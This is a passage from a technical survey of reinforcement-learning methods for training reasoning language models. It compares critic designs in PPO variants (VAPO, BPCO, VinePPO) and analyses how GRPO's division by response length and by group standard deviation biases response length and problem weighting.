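This can be reconciled with the earlier experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues and by DeepSeek, in which $\lambda=1$ did best. Lowering a shared $\lambda$ damages the critic's targets along with the policy's advantages, but separate settings can reduce the policy's noise without damaging the critic's targets.

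Yuan and colleagues also report that VC-PPO scored 29.4% without separate lambdas. That version matches the $\lambda_\pi=1$ run on a science test too, so it probably used 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, the drop from 41.9% measures the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy and does not test a critic trained at 0.95. In the main comparison, which allowed 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%.

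### Matching lambda to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda_\pi$ treats short and long responses very differently. At 0.95, the weights $1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\lambda)=20$, so an advantage reflects roughly the next 20 tokens whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make this horizon proportional to the response length $L$. Setting $1/(1-\lambda_\pi)=\alpha L$ gives length-adaptive GAE:

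$$\lambda_\pi=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $(1-1/(\alpha L))^L\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, which hardly depends on the length. It can still be tiny. VAPO uses $\alpha=0.05$, so the weight is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. Qi and colleagues later chose $\alpha=0.4$. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the settings compare as follows:

| Setting | $\lambda_\pi$ | Reward's weight at the first token | Halfway | 500 tokens before the end |
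|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.99 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.998 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With VAPO's setting, the actual reward directly affects only the last part of a response. Earlier tokens depend on the critic, so a good critic is essential. Venkatraman and colleagues tested a $\lambda_\pi$ much closer to 1 than VAPO's, about 0.99989, on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles. This value gives the reward a weight of 0.4 at the start of an 8,192-token response, and it clearly beat $\lambda_\pi=1$. They point out that most earlier comparisons went straight from 1 to values such as 0.95, missing this narrow range.

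VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. Yue and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with none of the changes | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive GAE | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without an extra loss that imitates correct responses | 54 |
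| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three repairs to the critic and its advantages matter most. Without critic pretraining, the model collapsed much as it did under plain PPO, when it answered without reasoning, like the early guesser in the example. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to 33 to the reward fading as it passes back through the response, a problem the VC-PPO ablation probably missed.

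VAPO's lead over critic-free training is harder to attribute to its critic. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, scored 50 with the same base model, ten points below VAPO. But VAPO's imitation loss, which DAPO lacks, accounts for about six points. VAPO also samples 16 responses for each prompt, so its result does not show that a critic can replace group sampling.

### Why explained variance can look excellent

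Developers usually judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in its targets that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_t-V_\phi(s_t))}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_t)}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the critic's predictions fit the targets perfectly and 0 when the critic always predicts the same number. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, points out that if the targets are actual rewards, a negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise to the advantages.

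A high explained variance is less informative when the targets contain the critic's own predictions. At $\lambda_V=0.99$, the target at most points of a long response is an average of the predictions over roughly the next 100 tokens. A critic whose predictions change slowly will match that average almost perfectly, even if its predictions are all wrong. Qi and colleagues found that explained variance rose rapidly toward 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. It fell to plausible levels when they measured it against actual rewards.

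Even when measured against actual rewards, a critic can have a high explained variance just by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every token, according to the prompt, has an explained variance of 0.64 but provides no more information than a group baseline. A low explained variance can also be misleading, because if every prompt has a success rate of 0.5, even a perfect critic explains none of the variation in reward at the first token.

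### Telling good steps from bad ones

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a critic can identify the best next reasoning step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and estimated the true value of a partial solution by sampling 256 continuations and counting how many succeeded. They sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%), and it improved only slightly.

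The experiment used $\lambda=1$ and responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so neither a fading reward nor extreme length can explain the critic's failure. Its explained variance, measured against the estimated true values, was between 0.7 and 0.9. But most steps barely changed the chance of success, so a critic could account for most of the variation and still miss the few steps that mattered. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble text the critic has already seen, while later steps are more varied.

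VinePPO replaces the critic's value estimate with the average reward of nine continuations, which the policy writes from each reasoning step. These estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, while the critic started lower and reached 65%. The extra sampling made each training step up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller model in about one third. The method is much less attractive for long reasoning, which has more steps to continue from and longer continuations.

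More recent critics have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compared neighboring checkpoints within a response and measured how often the critic got the direction of change right. It did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. The usual repair, $\lambda_V=1$, gives every token of a response the same target $R$. For a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

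$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the response. In the earlier example, the five accurate predictions for a response that earned 1 were 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.90, which give a loss of 0.255. A critic that predicted their average, 0.56, at all five tokens would have a loss of 0.194, although its predictions would be less informative. Over enough responses the accurate critic still has the lower loss, because its predictions are also lower in responses that fail. With limited data, however, flat predictions are easier to learn. Neighboring tokens make this worse because their texts are almost identical, so they repeatedly push the critic's weights in almost the same direction.

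Li and colleagues therefore apply the critic's loss at only three or four widely spaced points in each response. On seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with this change, 37.6% with ordinary PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 50.5% with the change, 48.5% with ordinary PPO and 47.9% with GRPO. When the three points were chosen at random, the smaller model averaged 36.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO, so using fewer points cannot alone explain the gain. The spacing, or using the same relative positions every time, seems to matter.

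Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. Their critic produces one number per token, and the running sum of these numbers is the predicted log-odds of success, so each number represents a change in the predicted chance of success. With the policy held fixed, this raised the share of changes whose direction the critic predicted correctly from 50.7% to 52.7%. Policies trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than those trained with PPO at the two model sizes. These gains are large compared with the small improvement in predicting direction, so better credit for individual steps may not be the only cause.

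### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues looked for the remaining faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 responses. A sound training method should therefore bring the reward close to 100%, and a shortfall would mean the method was at fault. They used scores on AIME 2025 to check whether the learning carried over to new problems. They started from PPO with $\lambda=1$ and changed one component at a time.

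The training reward rose at first and then collapsed because of PPO's clipping rule, not the critic. PPO limits the ratio by which a token's probability can change. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a probability of 0.90 can fall to 0.72 before clipping stops the update, while a probability of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, a variant that sets the same limit on the absolute change for every token, and training became stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again because the critic's errors entered the advantages. They kept this setting as a stress test while they worked on the critic.

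The next fault was in the critic's output. A critic normally ends in a linear layer, which can produce any number, although the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 must also lie between 0 and 1. The critic did predict values outside this range. Qi and colleagues passed the layer's output $z$ through a function that cannot leave it:

$$V_\phi=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

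With this bound the training reward approached 1, even at $\lambda=0.99$. Using actual rewards as the critic's targets, as in VC-PPO, then made learning faster and steadier.

They also removed advantage normalization, a step in many PPO implementations that subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. As the policy masters the problems, its advantages and updates should shrink, but the division prevents this. If the standard deviation has dropped to 0.05, dividing by it makes the advantages 20 times larger, and by then much of what it amplifies is noise. Subtracting the mean can also reverse an update. In a batch with a mean advantage of 0.05, an advantage of +0.02 becomes negative. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same, and AIME 2025 scores held up better.

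The last change was length-adaptive GAE, a formula also used in SAO, a method for training agents. A fixed $\lambda_\pi$ of 0.99 fitted the 1,460 problems fastest, but the AIME score peaked and then declined. Setting $\lambda_\pi=1$ avoided the decline but slowed learning. Length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise. The full recipe is called Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO).

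A method that fits a small set of solvable problems may still train poorly on new ones, so Qi and colleagues moved to about 40,300 problems and responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO and with a critic-based method that already had separate lambdas and length-adaptive GAE. All three used DPPO and the same total number of responses. BPCO beat the other two methods in training reward and on AIME 2025. The researchers then trained two larger models, each with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. BPCO beat Dr. GRPO on one and roughly matched it on the other. On one of these models, the older critic-based method stopped improving after the first 100 steps.

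Dr. GRPO and BPCO used the same number of responses in each update, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 per prompt and BPCO sampled one, so BPCO saw 16 times as many different prompts. The comparison shows that BPCO works as a whole, but it cannot separate the benefit of finer credit from the benefit of more varied problems. Of BPCO's two new elements, the bound has stronger support from the ablations on the larger dataset. Removing it slowed learning and lowered the AIME score, while restoring batch normalization made only a modest difference.

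### Critics that see the answer

The critic is used only during training, so it can be given information that the policy lacks, such as the reference answer. It can then check whether a partial solution is leading toward that answer, which is much easier than solving the problem.

Giving the critic the reference answer need not bias the policy. At $\lambda=1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, and a baseline can use a fixed reference answer without adding bias. The correct prediction is still the policy's chance of success from the current point in the response, but knowing the answer makes it easier to learn. At $\lambda$ below 1, an inaccurate critic adds bias whether or not it has seen the answer.

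The ending of the response being scored is not a valid input to the critic. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes how a critic that sees the complete response and its reward copies the reward. Its loss, the usual measure of a critic, falls to zero, but every advantage $R-V$ is also zero, so the policy learns nothing.

Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics suitable extra information in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. Training rewards were higher than with an ordinary critic in all four, and higher than with a group baseline wherever they tested one. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle before it can judge a move. Extra information helped even when no reference answer was available. In a task that involved predicting what programs do, the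 critic was given three other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group baseline on this task, and the informed critic did better than both.

For critics that receive no extra information, the same researchers also tried a safeguard, which sets the baseline to a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses. The weight starts entirely on the group mean and shifts toward the critic as its predictions improve. This did better than the critic alone on all four tasks, though it still did worse than the group baseline on Sudoku.

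Better predictions from the critic do not guarantee a better policy. When Qi and colleagues trained on 1,460 problems, showing the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster, but the AIME 2025 score peaked earlier and then fell. The more efficient updates made the policy overfit the small training set sooner, so it did worse on new problems. On the 40,300 problems, where overfitting was less of a risk, the same information improved the AIME score. On open-ended tasks that another model graded against a list of criteria, showing the critic those criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

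Wei and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics. At the last token, an informed critic explained 97% of the variation in reward and an ordinary critic explained 53%, yet the accuracy of the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points. The two critics performed almost identically near the start of a response. The extra information helped the informed critic most at the end, when the policy had few decisions left to make.

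### Unfinished responses, reward ranges and compute

Developers often leave responses that hit the length limit out of training, because their low rewards may be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is risky with a critic. If neither the policy nor the critic learns from unfinished responses, the policy maximizes its reward only among the responses it finishes. A policy that finishes 90% of its responses and gets 60% of those right succeeds 54% of the time, while one that finishes 20% and gets 90% of those right succeeds only 18% of the time. Training that ignores unfinished responses favors the second policy because more of its finished responses are right. In the paper's experiment with programming problems, the share of unfinished responses climbed toward 100%.

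Zhou and colleagues drop unfinished responses from the policy's training but keep them in the critic's. They also give less weight in the critic's loss to prompts whose rewards vary widely, since these otherwise dominate its updates. With these changes and smaller critic batches, the best validation scores were 14.9% higher than PPO's in relative terms on programming, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search tasks, based on one run per method and task. The weighting requires an estimate of how much each prompt's rewards vary, which they took from groups of 16 or 32 responses, so this version loses a critic's advantage of needing only one response per prompt.

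BPCO keeps that advantage but requires known limits on the smallest and largest possible reward. These are trivial to set when answers are right or wrong, but harder when the reward is, for example, how many times faster a program becomes, which Zhou and colleagues note can range from about 1 to more than 100 depending on the task. Qi and colleagues tested only mathematics and graded criteria, so their evidence does not cover such cases.

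All of the repairs still require computation and memory for a second network, the critic. Qi and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues left this out of their comparisons, which matched methods by the number of responses. The *T1* researchers trained a 122-billion-parameter critic, the same size as their policy, for a full pass through the training tasks before they first updated the policy. They ran the two networks in turn on the same processors to avoid buying more hardware.

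## Does dividing by response length make wrong answers longer?

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response, which divides each token's advantage by the response's length. This can favor long wrong answers.

Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the update discourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly. For two correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so the update favors the short one. Liu and colleagues described this length bias in March 2025.

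### Why the division matters

On the first update from a batch, before clipping has any effect, a response with advantage $A$ and length $L$ contributes

$$\frac{A}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Dividing the loss by response length $L$ has the same effect as replacing the advantage $A$ with $A/L$ in an undivided loss. Training therefore proceeds as if the short wrong answer had an advantage of −0.01 and the long one an advantage of −0.001. The policy can make a wrong answer's effective advantage less negative just by writing more.

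Dividing by length also stops the baseline from canceling out on average, because the baseline becomes $b/L$, and $L$ depends on the tokens the model chooses. If rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a wrong answer without a baseline would count for $0/L=0$ at any length. Subtracting the baseline changes this to $-b/L$, which is closer to zero for longer answers.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more token terms to sum, so its total does not shrink. In the example, both wrong answers have a total weight of −1. But whether the model gives the short answer or the long one depends on particular tokens, and at those tokens the weights differ by a factor of ten. Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of a short and a long correct answer, and similarly conclude that the short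 answer's first token is generally reinforced more strongly.

They also offer an explanation that does not depend on dividing by length. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends a wrong response, which makes the model more likely to continue. But with an unbiased update, this effect averages out to the true advantage of stopping, so it lengthens responses only where continuing would earn a higher reward.

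### Why the average length can go either way

Dividing by response length favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones, so its effect on average length depends on the mix of wrong and correct answers. Suppose the policy has four equally likely responses to a problem, and treat each response as a single choice. The average update raises a response's probability if its advantage divided by its length is above the average of the four, and lowers it if that value is below the average.

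| Response | Advantage | Advantage divided by length | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.0020 | +0.0036 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.0020 | +0.0036 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.0084 |
| Wrong, 1,900 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 | +0.0011 |

The long wrong answer becomes more likely, and the average length rises. Without the division, both wrong answers would become less likely by the same amount, and the average length would fall because the wrong answers are longer on average than the correct ones. In this example, the rise also depends on the quick wrong guess. If both wrong answers had 1,000 tokens, the average length would fall with or without the division.

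Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the effect of accuracy on response length minor in GRPO. They argue that responses should get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low, but that the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. This is consistent with the fact that the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero.

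Training on only one kind of answer removes this balance. Dividing by length then favors shorter responses if all the answers are correct and longer ones if all are wrong, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a matching result for a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO, where models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained on only correct ones.

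Clipping can also affect whether dividing by length makes responses longer or shorter. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, also divides by length, but it clips whole responses instead of single tokens. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method, responses grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. They attribute the collapse to clipping that removed more wrong answers than correct ones, so the pull toward short correct answers dominated. Removing the division from GSPO increased the average response from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another.

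### The experiments on Qwen and Llama

To test their correction, Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO.

At first, reward and response length rose together under both methods. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but grew less under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, incorrect responses were also much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was similar.

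Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Under GRPO, both accuracy and response length rose, which could look like the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

These comparisons support the predicted effect but do not isolate it, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. The models were also small.

### The same division in PPO code

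Liu and colleagues then examined PPO. In their formula, the loss is the sum of the token terms, without division by length. But the code of all five open-source projects they checked (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided each response's loss by its length, a practice that predates GRPO. They suspect it came from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of a fixed length. Dividing by a fixed length only rescales the loss, but responses in reinforcement learning vary in length.

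The bias therefore comes from how the code averages losses, not from the absence of a critic. PPO has it if its code divides by response length, and a group-based method avoids it by leaving out that division. This also affects the evidence on reasoning, because SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used PPO when they reported that responses grew longer.

Fatemi and colleagues saw responses grow longer even when length didn't affect the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses still got longer as the loss fell. Their analysis considers a loss divided by response length, with $\lambda=0.95$. At that setting, the critic's prediction error at the final token affects only about the last 20 tokens, and averaging over a longer response dilutes it further. A long failure therefore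 has a smaller loss than a short one. A GRPO group in which every response fails would have produced no update.

### Two ways to remove the division

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response length. Every token with the same advantage then has the same weight throughout training.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, instead add up the token terms of the whole group and divide by the group's total number of tokens. They objected that GRPO's averaging gave little weight to the reasoning in good long responses and failed to discourage the gibberish and repetition they often saw in very long ones.

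The three rules give the two wrong answers from the start of this section the following weights, before averaging over the two responses. Dr. GRPO's constant is 2,000.

| Rule | Each token of the 100-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0100 | −0.0010 | −1 | −1 |
| DAPO | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.18 | −1.82 |
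| Dr. GRPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

Within one group, DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's corrections differ only in scale. Across groups, they weight tokens differently because DAPO in effect divides by each group's average length. If one group's responses were ten times as long as another's, DAPO would give each token in the longer responses a tenth of the weight, while Dr. GRPO would give tokens in both groups the same weight.

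In *DAPO*'s experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding the new averaging raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42. Yu and colleagues kept it because training was more stable and they considered the growth in response length healthier. The same change seemed to matter more in VAPO.

### What the corrections cost

Both corrections give long responses more total weight. In the table, the long answer has ten times the influence of the short one, whereas GRPO gives them equal influence. The extra weight makes the update noisier, because a long response contains more random choices. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question and found that gradient variance grew roughly in proportion to response length.

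If the variance is proportional to length and responses of every length have the same average gradient, GRPO's averaging has the least noise relative to the size of the update. Dr. GRPO and DAPO tie for the second-lowest relative noise. For responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, theirs is 1.74 times GRPO's, so they would need about three times as many samples for the same precision.

He and colleagues compared the three averaging rules using the same advantage formula, so their results isolate the effect of the averaging rule. On CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% with GRPO's rule, 80.0% with DAPO's and 78.1% with Dr. GRPO's. On mathematics, the three rules' scores were within 0.7 points of each other at both model sizes tested.

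Their own method, VL Norm, scored 84.7% on the same puzzle. It keeps GRPO's relative weights within a group but rescales them so that the total update does not shrink as responses grow. They call the result unbiased, but this assumes that a response's length is unrelated to its average gradient. That assumption fails if wrong answers tend to be longer. In the version used for the puzzle, a token in a 100-token wrong answer still gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one, so the preference for long wrong answers remains.

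A second problem arises when wrong answers are longer than correct ones. GRPO's advantages balance when each response counts equally, but not when each token does. If wrong answers are twice as long on average, they get twice the total weight of correct ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bias. The term is debatable, since the policy gradient adds up all tokens without dividing by length, but the imbalance may still make training less stable.

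Huang and colleagues propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weighting each average by its number of responses. All wrong tokens then count equally, and the two sides balance again. They compared this rule with GRPO's and DAPO's on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. At the end of training, the average accuracy on six tests was:

| Model and training set | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Separate averages |
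|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

DAPO's rule reached a higher peak than GRPO's in three of the four settings but finished ahead in only one. Huang and colleagues explain the difference between the models by their response lengths. The larger model's responses varied more in length, which makes GRPO's equal treatment of responses more harmful. The smaller model had a wider gap in length between correct and wrong answers, which makes DAPO's rule more harmful.

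### How much of the growth is an artifact?

The length bias cannot explain all the growth in reasoning models' response length, because responses also grew under Dr. GRPO. If longer reasoning solves more problems, an unbiased update will also lengthen responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the bias best explains the extra growth after the reward began to level off. Response length followed a similar pattern under DAPO's averaging in *FIPO* (2026), first rising and then reaching a plateau.

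DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case of growing responses, and Liu and colleagues measured its answers to 500 MATH questions. The averages below are in characters:

| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Dividing by response length should have favored short correct answers, but correct answers grew as much as wrong ones. Wrong answers were already about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before reinforcement learning, probably because harder questions need more work and produce more errors. The comparison is imperfect, since R1-Zero solves many questions that the base model got wrong. Still, it provides little evidence that the bias caused most of the growth.

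A smaller measurement is closer to the predicted pattern. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model's answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Incorrect answers grew 5%, from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at about 212. The sample is small, and the comparison covers only early training.

At a much larger scale, dividing by response length had the opposite effect to the one Liu and colleagues found. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a 104-billion-parameter base model with and without the division. Responses grew substantially without it and stayed flat with it. For a trillion-parameter model, they then left out the division in the first stage to encourage long reasoning and restored it in a later stage to stop responses from growing without limit.

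Tang and colleagues explain that a loss that isn't divided by response length gives longer correct responses more credit. But it also penalizes longer wrong responses more. The flat response length under division is still consistent with both effects if the pull toward short correct answers was stronger than the pull toward long wrong ones. The base model started with short responses, and division would have given the first long correct ones little weight per token.

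*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses also got longer during training on prompts that the model already answered correctly every time. GRPO's advantages are all zero for these prompts, so dividing by length cannot affect them directly, and the growth must have carried over from other prompts. Tang and colleagues saw the same growth during training without the division, so the division is not necessary for it.

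Dividing by response length does not always make responses longer. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), a model trained to reason about code began with long, repetitive responses, about 35% of which hit the length limit. GRPO made them shorter as the reward rose. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses to questions about audio shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, because the model learned to answer without reasoning.

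## Does dividing by the group's standard deviation change which problems are learned?

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes the advantage. This number is small when nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, and that normalizing over a whole batch would avoid this question-level difficulty bias. Their experiments do not isolate the effect, but a short calculation gives it exactly for right-or-wrong rewards.

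### The update from one group

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses to a problem are correct. The standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so each correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average change of weights that makes a correct response more likely, and $\bar s_-$ for the same average over incorrect responses. Bay and Yearick add up the whole group's contribution to the first update on a batch, leaving aside the division by length:

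$$g=\frac1G\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac1\sigma\cdot\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, the update is simply $\sigma$ times $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ gives the direction of the update, toward the correct responses and away from the incorrect ones, and $\sigma$ scales it. Without the division, there is no $\sigma$ in the denominator and the factor is $\sigma^2$. For groups of eight, the two factors are:

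| Correct responses | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the division, $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Without it, $\sigma^2$ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the factor for a group with one correct response from 44% to 66% of the factor for an evenly split group. Hard problems therefore gain relative weight, but still get smaller updates than problems with evenly split groups if the contrasts are similar in size.

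Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rare response in a nearly unanimous group a larger advantage than any response in an evenly split group, but the average size of the advantages is smaller in the nearly unanimous group. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven have advantages of −0.38, so the average size is 0.66. In an even split, every advantage has a size of 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as making nearly unanimous groups "louder" than evenly split ones, which is true of the rare response but not of the group as a whole.

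*Cord* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in masked text, leaves out the division mainly because it can bias the gradient. The paper is also concerned about the large advantage that the division gives a lone response, which grows with the square root of the group size and is about 8 in a group of 64.

The division also changes how much noise each group adds. With one correct response out of eight, $\bar s_+$ comes from a single response and is very noisy. If single responses scatter around the average for their own kind with variance $v$, the contrast has variance

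$$\frac{v}{k}+\frac{v}{G-k}=\frac{v}{G\sigma^2}$$

With the division, the update is the contrast times $\sigma$, and its variance is $v/G$ for every mixed group. Without the division, the update is the contrast times $\sigma^2$, and its variance is $\sigma^2v/G$, which is smaller for lopsided groups. The division therefore makes a lopsided group add as much noise as an even one, although the lopsided group's average update is smaller.

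### What GRPO maximizes

In a very large group, the share of correct responses is close to the success rate $p$, so $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The true gradient of the success rate is $p(1-p)$ times the average contrast, which is exactly the update without the division. Dr. GRPO therefore raises the average success rate itself. With the division, the update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right)$$

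because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, therefore describe GRPO as RLOO with a different objective. The new objective rises from 0 to $\pi$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, and it is steepest near the two ends. Statisticians have long used the same function because it makes the variance of an observed proportion nearly the same at every $p$.

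When groups are very large, a small gain in the success rate $p$ carries a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Real groups are smaller. For a group of eight, the identity gives a weight equal to the average of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ over all the groups the policy might produce, divided by $p(1-p)$.

| Success rate | 1% or 99% | 5% or 95% | 10% or 90% | 25% or 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
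| GRPO, very large group | 10.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, group of 8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, group of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

With eight responses, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.33, so the weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65. A problem with a 5% success rate then has 1.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, whereas the large-group formula gives 2.3 times. The arcsine objective therefore overstates the difficulty bias at common group sizes.

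*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success rate at any group size. A higher success rate on a problem therefore always counts as an improvement, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much a gain on one problem counts relative to a gain on another.

Venkatraman and colleagues set the division aside as a stability detail. Yao, Wang and colleagues argue in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) that it is part of the objective. This matters when developers penalize drift from a reference model. If they subtract the penalty from the reward before dividing, the penalty changes the standard deviation and therefore the weight of the whole problem. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, and four have a penalty of 0.01 and four a penalty of 0.02. The division turns this difference into advantages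 of +1 and −1, as large as those in a group with four right and four wrong responses. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the correctness reward alone and apply the penalty afterwards.

### A bias or a useful emphasis?

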